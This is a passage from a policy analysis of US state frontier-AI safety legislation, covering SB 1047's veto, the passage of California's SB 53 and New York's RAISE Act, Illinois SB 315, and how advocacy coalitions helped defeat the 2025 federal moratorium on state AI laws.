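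On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". Amodei set out pros and cons but never asked Newsom to sign, so the letter was weaker than an endorsement, though supporters later described it as one. It did undercut the claim that no leading developer could accept the bill, since Anthropic said complying was feasible.

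### The opposition

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill. Nine organizations had registered their opposition by the April hearing. By June the list had grown to 19, with the addition of groups such as insurance managers, fuel retailers and a land title association. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected separately. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and thought the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to ThePrint. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all Democratic members of Congress from the Bay Area, also opposed the bill.

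Opponents mainly objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its harmful uses. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies, made this the main argument of a joint letter asking for a veto. On this view, a model is a general tool, and the law should punish people who misuse it, for example to attack a power grid. Anthropic had answered in July that AI developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their product to refuse to help a terrorist.

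Opponents also feared that any liability for later misuse would stop developers from releasing open-source models near the frontier, because a developer can't control what people do with a model once they download it. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development, argued that start-ups would lose access to advanced models. The amendments on shutdown and retraining addressed part of this concern, but a company could still be liable if someone downloaded its model and used it to cause a catastrophe that they could not easily have caused without it.

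CalChamber also complained that developers had to certify that a model was safe before training it, but had to train it to find out. Senate staff replied that this misread the bill, which let developers who couldn't certify a model train it with precautions. The staff were right, and the Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, was wrong to suggest that the bill's "transparent aim" was to stop the development of large models. But the Assembly committee also found the arrangement confusing and removed it from the bill.

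Some critics rejected the bill's premise. Researchers and students at California universities called its public benefits "unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement that CalChamber (2024) publicized. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, told KQED that the bill should have regulated concrete applications rather than "hypothetical risks."

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the first version 32–1 in May. The Assembly's privacy committee approved its stricter text 8–0 in June, with three Republicans not voting, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). On 28 August the Assembly passed the weakened bill 49–15, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–9.

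Newsom waited until almost the last moment to veto the bill. He opposed standards based solely on a model's size and computing power, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and wanted the law to consider whether a system would be used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In his veto message, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he warned that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding month. He convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and others, to propose "workable guardrails". Li had publicly criticized the bill and had founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

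Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text. Wiener had made the August concessions partly to satisfy Newsom, apparently without knowing what Newsom wanted.

### Why did it fail?

Campaigners for the bill blamed its failure on industry pressure. Olle blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry", and FLI's Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, attacked the companies' "furious lobbying" against testing they had already promised to do. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This makes it plausible that Conway influenced Newsom's decision, but doesn't show that he did.

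In his veto message, Newsom used an argument about small models that the bill's opponents had been making for months. In April, CalChamber's coalition told the Senate committee that small models could be riskier than large ones, and that the bill's definition was therefore both too broad and too narrow. The blogger doubted that anyone believed this argument, and the trade groups weren't asking for rules on small models.

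Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". The early text gives this some support, since it included price controls, a new agency and a perjury clause, none of which was essential to testing models for dangerous abilities.

Yet there is little sign that removing them won over any opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements on 19 August but still saw "substantial problems". CalChamber's coalition told the Assembly in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements premature. Votes against it in the Senate rose from one to nine even as the text got weaker. The concessions may have helped it through the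 Assembly, but the most organized opponents objected to any rules on model development, and the bill's purpose was to impose such rules.

Opponents also predicted that the bill would seriously damage the industry, but investors do not seem to have believed them. A prediction market had put the chance of Newsom signing at 33 percent, so a veto should have lifted AI shares if the bill had been a grave threat. Astral Codex Ten found that four large AI-related stocks rose by an average of 0.5 percent after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. One day's prices are not enough to establish whether the bill would have harmed the industry, especially start-ups that are not publicly traded.

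The sponsors rarely mentioned extinction. They talked about cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime", and Calvin told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that AI "wakes up and kills everyone". But CAIS had quoted its 2023 statement on extinction risk to the Senate committee, whose staff noted that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed it. The Assembly committee's analysis began with a letter from AI company employees that warned of human extinction, and then recommended a stricter bill. The warnings seem to have helped persuade legislators, or at least not to have put them off.

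Catastrophic risk mattered less to some of the later supporters. According to Ball, some of the actors dismissed it and backed the bill because they disliked AI. SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom was mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, although some artists later signed an open letter that focused more on existential risk. A campaign built around extinction would probably have had trouble recruiting these supporters.

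The bill's subject made it easier to dismiss as science fiction. Newsom agreed that the risks were real, which Wiener welcomed, but Newsom rejected a law that singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. That design came from the worry about catastrophes in general, and a bill limited to biological weapons and cyberattacks would probably have had the same threshold.

After the veto, some supporters proposed a broader bill that would also address the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules or protection for whistleblowers. Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the bill had already been a compromise, and that he was surprised to find socialist magazines on his side. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was closer to Ball's advice.

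## Why did the coalitions behind SB 53 and the RAISE Act succeed after SB 1047 failed?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three sponsors were the same. The California Senate's final votes were also nearly identical, at 29–9 in 2024 and 29–8 in 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The coalition had already gotten a bill through the legislature, so the different outcome depended mostly on the governor and on what he would have to accept by signing. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, but only after the legislators who wrote it agreed to replace most of it with language from SB 53.

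### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began as a small bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes a version that would only have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. Wiener added rules for AI developers in July 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill 37–0.

Most of SB 53's rules apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model from theft, and how it responds to accidents. The company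 must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. Developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

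SB 53 requires a company to explain whether and how it manages these risks, and then to do what it said it would do, but it does not set a standard for managing them. If a company's tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 53 does not stop the company from releasing it, whereas SB 1047 would have if the risk was unreasonable.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
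|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | No release | No restriction |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duties |
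| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent, if a violation caused or threatened harm | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. For a company just large enough to fall under SB 53's main rules, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fines could add up, though. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly limit the total for a continuing violation, so a state might be able to penalize several violations in one day.

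### The governor's own experts

Wiener complained in 2024 that Newsom gave him no input while there was still time to change SB 1047. In 2025, Wiener had a report from experts Newsom had chosen. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published it in June.

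The experts compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, so the experts wanted them to disclose their risk assessments and safety practices. They also recommended that developers report accidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. They thought whistleblowers needed more protection because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

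Three weeks later, Wiener put most of this into SB 53. Encode (2025) described the new text as applying the experts' findings and writing into law the voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener argued that this would create a level playing field. Newsom could still have vetoed the bill, but he would have had to explain what was wrong with advice he had requested.

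The report did not support everything in the final law. It emphasized independent evaluation of companies' safety practices, but the legislature removed compulsory audits. It also cautioned against using company size to decide which companies to regulate, since small ones such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. SB 53 nonetheless applies its main rules only to companies above a revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted the report's warning about size when they argued against the bill.

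Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his veto message, in which he faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its main rules cover even fewer developers. Newsom may have changed his mind, or he may have minded a size threshold much less because the duties attached to it were light. He had also complained in the veto message about "stringent standards", and SB 53 has few of them.

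### What the sponsors gave up

The Assembly's privacy committee had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10–0. On 5 September, near the end of the session, Wiener amended the bill to meet opponents' objections. The committee's analysis lists more than a dozen concessions, including these:

- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
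- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommendations every year.
- Contractors, who include many outside testers, lost whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they had actually caused harm.
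- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They send the state confidential summaries.
- Cities and counties may no longer make their own rules for frontier models.

Audits were probably the most important of these, because without them the state has to rely on companies to report whether they are following their plans. A whistleblower could expose a false report, but a contractor who did so would take a greater risk than an employee.

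The concessions won over few opponents but made many less hostile. CalChamber's coalition had dismissed SB 1047 as beyond repair. In September 2025, CalChamber and its two partners thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed what they still wanted, such as 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a fine. The committee recorded nine groups that opposed SB 53 or wanted further amendments, fewer than half as many as had registered opposition to SB 1047 by June 2024. Some of the nine may not have had time to update their positions after the amendments.

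### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. In 2024 the company had told Newsom only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but this time it urged the legislature to pass the bill.

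SB 53 contained most of what Anthropic had requested in 2024, including freedom to choose what its safety plan contains and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had been willing to accept that year.

In its letter, Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply. But it also made a good argument for such a law. Voluntary practices may not last, because companies in a close race have a growing incentive to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A legal requirement removes the competitive advantage of cutting back first.

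The endorsement came too late to explain why the bill got as far as it did. It may have mattered more to Newsom, who could now say that a leading California AI company supported the law.

### One sponsor leaves, and its people stay

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor for SB 53. Neither group appears to have explained the change publicly.

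The best clue to why the later coalitions succeeded is the movement of staff between organizations. Nathan Calvin, who led the Action Fund's work on SB 1047, moved to Encode (Encode, *Nathan Calvin*). The Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* calls him a central figure behind SB 53. The co-founder and chief executive of the Secure AI Project had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. The coalition thus lost an organization but kept much of its experience, and Wiener's office could keep working with someone it knew.

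The Action Fund is also missing from the committee's list of supporters. Staff moves don't explain this, since registering support takes little effort. The group had turned toward national security and federal policy, so a state transparency bill may not have been a priority. It may also have sent a letter too late, or sent none because its former colleagues were already handling the matter. There is no sign that it opposed SB 53.

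The list has 56 entries, three of them for Encode under different names. The AI safety organizations on it include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be trying to deceive their developers. The state labor federation, SEIU California and the iron workers backed Wiener again. The University of California, the likely home of CalCompute, also supported the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had written to Newsom about SB 1047, is not on the list. PauseAI and MIRI are also missing, as they were from the SB 1047 lists.

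Economic Security California Action gained more from SB 53 than from SB 1047, if only because SB 53 became law. The law kept CalCompute, a computing cluster that a consortium will design if the legislature provides the money. The group's director, Teri Olle, described it in July as "a public option for cloud computing". After the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) listed wider access to computing power before the safety rules in its summary of the law's effects. If the group's alliance with the safety groups began as a trade, that trade still held.

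### From extinction to social media

At least a dozen groups on the list work on children's safety or represent young people. They also made up most of the 23 organizations that signed a letter to Newsom on 24 September 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill. Encode (2025) and Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns for safer social media, head the signatories. Others include Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. Encode is the only signatory that is clearly an AI safety organization, though the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, comes close.

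The letter bases its case on experience with social media and never mentions extinction or biological weapons. The signatories argue that policymakers failed to see what was coming fifteen years ago, and that a generation of young people suffered for it. The companies that profited, they say, now lead the race in AI and are building their most advanced models into services that millions of young people use. They argue that if SB 53's rules had existed for social media, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who exposed harms at Facebook's parent company, could have come forward years earlier.

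The rest of the letter was written for Newsom in particular. It names the three leaders of the governor's expert group, quotes their report, and matches its recommendations to parts of the bill.

The comparison with social media is a good argument for disclosure in general but a weaker one for SB 53, which covers only catastrophes. Neither a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide nor the damage that social media did to children's mental health would meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The claim that the same companies lead in AI is also only partly true. It holds for Google and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not start as social media companies.

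Child-safety groups may have backed the bill anyway because it would set a precedent. If a state can require companies to publish their plans for preventing cyberattacks, it can later require plans for protecting children, and the companies that fight the first rule would probably fight the second. Signing also required little of these groups.

Encode seems to have drawn mainly on existing material and supporters for the letter. One passage describes developers reporting incidents to the attorney general, as in the July version of the bill, while the introduction correctly names the Office of Emergency Services. Of the 23 signatories, 18 were already on the Assembly committee's list two weeks earlier.

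Newsom signed SB 53 five days after the date of the letter. There is no evidence that the letter changed his mind, but its framing evidently suited him. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law will "enhance online safety", a phrase that fits a child-safety bill better than rules about weapons and runaway models.

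### New York's stronger bill

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning, wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that AI companies had not honored the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He sent the affected companies a first draft in 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill. Some suggested detailed changes, but others, particularly venture capital groups in California, did not engage and later spent heavily to defeat the bill.

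The RAISE Act passed the New York Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 on 12 June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. A month later, Wiener added similar but less strict rules to SB 53. The New York bill covered any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train its models, including start-ups with no revenue. It also covered companies that train a smaller model on the output of a large one, as DeepSeek reportedly did. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* explains as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

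Many of the RAISE Act's supporters resembled those in California. Encode backed the bill, and its vice-president, Adam Billen, argued that it would keep lawmakers from repeating their failure on social media. Accountable Tech (2025), which had campaigned for SB 1047, supported it along with youth activists. So did Hinton, labor groups, start-ups and investors. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), an article in the *Buffalo News*, argued that AI creates new risks if left unchecked, and the state's AFL-CIO labor federation posted it on its website. Transformer cites polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the act, a figure that warrants as much caution as the polls on SB 1047.

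The opponents were familiar too. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year. A super PAC funded by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress.

### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can negotiate over a bill after the legislature has passed it. If both sides agree, the governor signs the original, and the legislature passes the agreed changes as "chapter amendments" the following year. This gives the governor a lot of power over the final text, since the governor may otherwise veto the bill.

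Hochul waited almost six months before proposing changes to the RAISE Act. On 9 December she crossed out the entire bill and proposed language almost identical to SB 53, sources told Axios in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A source quoted in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* took the message to be "Take it or leave it". But ten days of negotiation restored some of what Hochul had removed.

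| | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | No release | No restriction | No restriction |
| Safety plan | Detailed, with protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A description of the company's approach | A detailed account of how the company handles risks |
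| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New regulator | None | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The final version also requires a company to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has happened. Under Hochul's proposal, as under SB 53, a company could have waited until it was certain, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explains. The new office has no equivalent in California. It can make rules, charge developers fees to fund its work, and publish an annual report, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

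Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That is a fair criticism of a phrase such as "appropriately reduce the risk", but it doesn't explain the smaller fines or the revenue threshold, which are no more specific than the provisions they replaced.

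Dayen, writing in the *American Prospect*, pointed to political fundraising. Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and the trade group Tech:NYC had each recently held a fundraiser for Hochul. But Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign, and Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, so that group's lobbying can't fully explain it. Hochul may have found it safest to copy a law that another Democratic governor had already signed and that the companies had accepted.

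### Did the supporters split?

Supporters were furious about the rewrite. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it, because California already held the same companies to the same rules. The LessWrong post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* had anticipated that Hochul might bargain the bill down to SB 53's level, and encouraged readers to phone her office.

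More than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul on 12 December to sign the act as the legislature had passed it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, organized their letter with ParentsTogether. The letter overstated the bill's scope more than the California letter had. Its example of a "catastrophic failure mode" that would block a release was a model that encourages self-harm in minors, although the bill's threshold was 100 people dead or seriously injured.

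On 15 December, the Tech Oversight Project was still demanding the RAISE Act "as passed by the legislature". Hochul signed a weaker, negotiated version on 19 December, and the next day the group celebrated a victory over "Big Tech AI Bullying". It listed the new state office among the law's achievements, although the parents' letter had praised the original bill for creating no new bureaucracy.

Other supporters also accepted the compromise. Gounardes called the amended act "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was not a ceiling. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that the California and New York laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". No organization that had campaigned for the RAISE Act is on record as rejecting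 the compromise. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the Senate approved the chapter amendments 58–1 in January 2026, the same margin by which it had passed the much stronger original, and Hochul signed them in March.

The groups had good reasons to unite behind the final RAISE Act. Bores and Gounardes had won back the 72-hour deadline and gained a regulator, so they could present the result as progress. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws the week before, which made any new state law look like a success. Public criticism would also have hurt Bores more than Hochul, just as the industry was trying to end his career. The groups were united, but none of them had to choose between signing and walking away, because Bores and Gounardes negotiated the deal. The groups only had to decide what to say about it afterwards.

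Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the final text, although OpenAI's president was paying for attacks on the law's author. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction" but still preferred a federal standard. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California.

### Coalition, concessions or governor

Too much changed in California between 2024 and 2025 to isolate one cause. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, Newsom's experts had endorsed its approach, Anthropic supported it, fewer trade groups objected, and child-safety groups were much more prominent among the supporters. But the 2024 coalition could already deliver a majority, since the legislature passed SB 1047 with almost the same final Senate vote as SB 53.

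New York offers a cleaner comparison because only the bill's text changed during December 2025, while the coalition and the legislature stayed the same. Hochul would not accept the version that both houses had passed by large majorities, and she signed the bill once it resembled California's law. This is good evidence that she decided how strong the law would be, but weaker evidence that she would have vetoed the original. Insiders told Transformer in October that they thought a veto was unlikely. The coalition deserves some credit for that, since it had made the bill popular and ensured that a veto would draw attention.

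Companies mostly supported the bills because of the concessions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the September amendments, and OpenAI praised the RAISE Act after Hochul had rewritten it. Their approval made the bills politically safer for both governors to sign, but the sponsors first had to give up audits, high fines or limits on release. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists also won some of the New York changes directly, by arguing that states should have uniform rules.

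The coalitions probably had the most influence on getting the bills written and passed, and on making it harder for a governor to veto them. They had much less influence over what the governors would sign. If Encode and its partners had insisted on SB 1047's rules a second time, Newsom would probably have vetoed them again.

### Illinois goes further

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, shows that a state AI safety bill can pass even if, unlike SB 53, it requires more than companies already do. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as building on the California and New York laws, and it has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York's. But it also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, which no other state had done. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously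 and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires audits, only ten months after California had dropped audits to placate opponents. By 2026 the leading companies already had to publish safety plans in California and were preparing to do so in New York, so Illinois was adding one duty to an existing system. AI safety experts told WIRED that SB 315 would be the country's leading check on the power of major AI companies (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). But the auditors will measure each company against its own commitments, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

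Encode lobbied for the Illinois audits, so it is the only SB 1047 sponsor with a documented role in all the later state laws. Economic Security California Action works in a different state, and it is unclear whether the Secure AI Project or the child-safety groups campaigned in Illinois. Encode may have rebuilt the coalition there or needed a much smaller one.

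## How was the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws defeated, and what did AI safety groups contribute?

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin is misleading because two days earlier its supporters seemed to have enough votes to keep it.

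### What the moratorium would have done

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a 2024 blog post, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Supporters argued that Congress needed time to write national rules, and that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules in the meantime. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Sam Altman made the same complaint in May 2025 to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

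Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, put a moratorium into the budget bill that month. It covered state and local laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organizations, feared that the last term could mean any computerized system. The House then limited the moratorium to systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

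Congress often preempts state laws, but it usually replaces them with a federal standard, as it did for food labels in 1990. The moratorium included no federal rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, though OpenAI and Google wanted a national framework to replace them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*.

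AI safety groups had reason to object to the moratorium, which would have kept California and New York from enforcing SB 53 and the RAISE Act even if they passed them. According to Obsolete, SB 1047 was probably a major inspiration for the preemption campaign.

### The broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. The Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Most people expected the moratorium to fail this test because it had almost nothing to do with the budget.

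Cruz solved this by attaching the moratorium to federal broadband grants. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. In late June, the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, decided that this satisfied them. Jason Van Beek, who had been a senior Senate aide for two decades and now lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Obsolete he was "shocked". FLI had not expected this fight so early.

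But the change also gave opponents a new argument. The $500 million was added to an existing $42.5 billion broadband program, and the wording might have allowed the government to withhold the $42.5 billion too. According to Axios, advocacy groups quickly publicized this danger, which brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. She reopened her decision on 26 June, and Cruz had to clarify that only states that took some of the new money would be bound. Encode AI (2025) argued that this was still a trap, since a state that accepted any of the $500 million would put its full share of the $42.5 billion at risk.

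Because states could avoid the moratorium by refusing new broadband money, it was weakest in the states where AI safety groups had achieved the most. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the broadband program, but Obsolete calculated that this was 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. New York could easily have refused the new money and kept the RAISE Act, and California could probably have done the same with SB 53. The safety groups may have kept fighting because they worried about the precedent, or about losing the chance to pass laws in poorer states.

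### Separate campaigns against the same provision

Several groups organized against the moratorium, mostly with their own lists of allies. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, brought together unions, civil rights groups, environmentalists and digital rights organizations. Its *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to House leaders dated 19 May, had 141 signatories, including the service workers' union SEIU, Greenpeace USA and Mozilla. Almost the same groups signed a letter to the Senate on 25 June, in which Demand Progress wrote that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable".

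A different alliance focused on children. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025) announced a letter from 77 groups, which it led with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The letter warned that the moratorium would prevent states from acting against sexualized AI companions or harmful social media algorithms. The same four organizations led another letter on 27 June, with more than 140 signatories. The number of organizations is slightly lower because the list includes entries such as "Child Safety Advocate" and "Social Psychologist and Author". Signatories included the NAACP and the teachers' union AFT, as well as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies, two conservative groups that would have been unusual on Demand Progress's list.

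The Leadership Conference organized a letter from more than 50 civil rights and allied groups, and Axios reported on it in June in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. The letter was mainly about discrimination. The signatories pointed out that Colorado, Virginia and Washington require independent tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and that police have wrongly arrested Black people because of faulty matches. They also said that no edits could fix the moratorium.

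State officials objected because Congress wanted to take away their power. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent). Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors also wrote to congressional leaders. They supported Trump's bill and his ambition for American dominance in AI, but opposed a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" (quoted in Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*).

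| Date (2025) | Who led the letter | Signatories | AI safety groups known to have signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | 141 organizations | Encode, ARI |
| 21 May | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 organizations | Encode |
| June | The Leadership Conference | More than 50 organizations | None |
| 25 June | Demand Progress | Nearly the same as on 19 May | Encode, ARI |
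| 27 June | Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media, Young People's Alliance | More than 140 organizations | Encode |
| 30 June | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, ARI | More than 130 organizations | Encode, ARI, FLI |

### Which AI safety groups took part

Besides signing letters, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) were among five groups that organized the state legislators' appeal, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an article apparently from the Transparency Coalition, another of the five. The other two were Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The groups chose a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota as the lead signatories so that the letter would be hard to dismiss as a product of California or New York.

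ARI also collected more than 25,000 petition signatures with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, Axios reported. By 17 June a larger effort that also included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and others had gathered more than 60,000, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). On 26 June ARI held a press conference at which Republican state lawmakers spoke against the moratorium. It also put journalists in touch with parents who blamed technology companies for their children's deaths.

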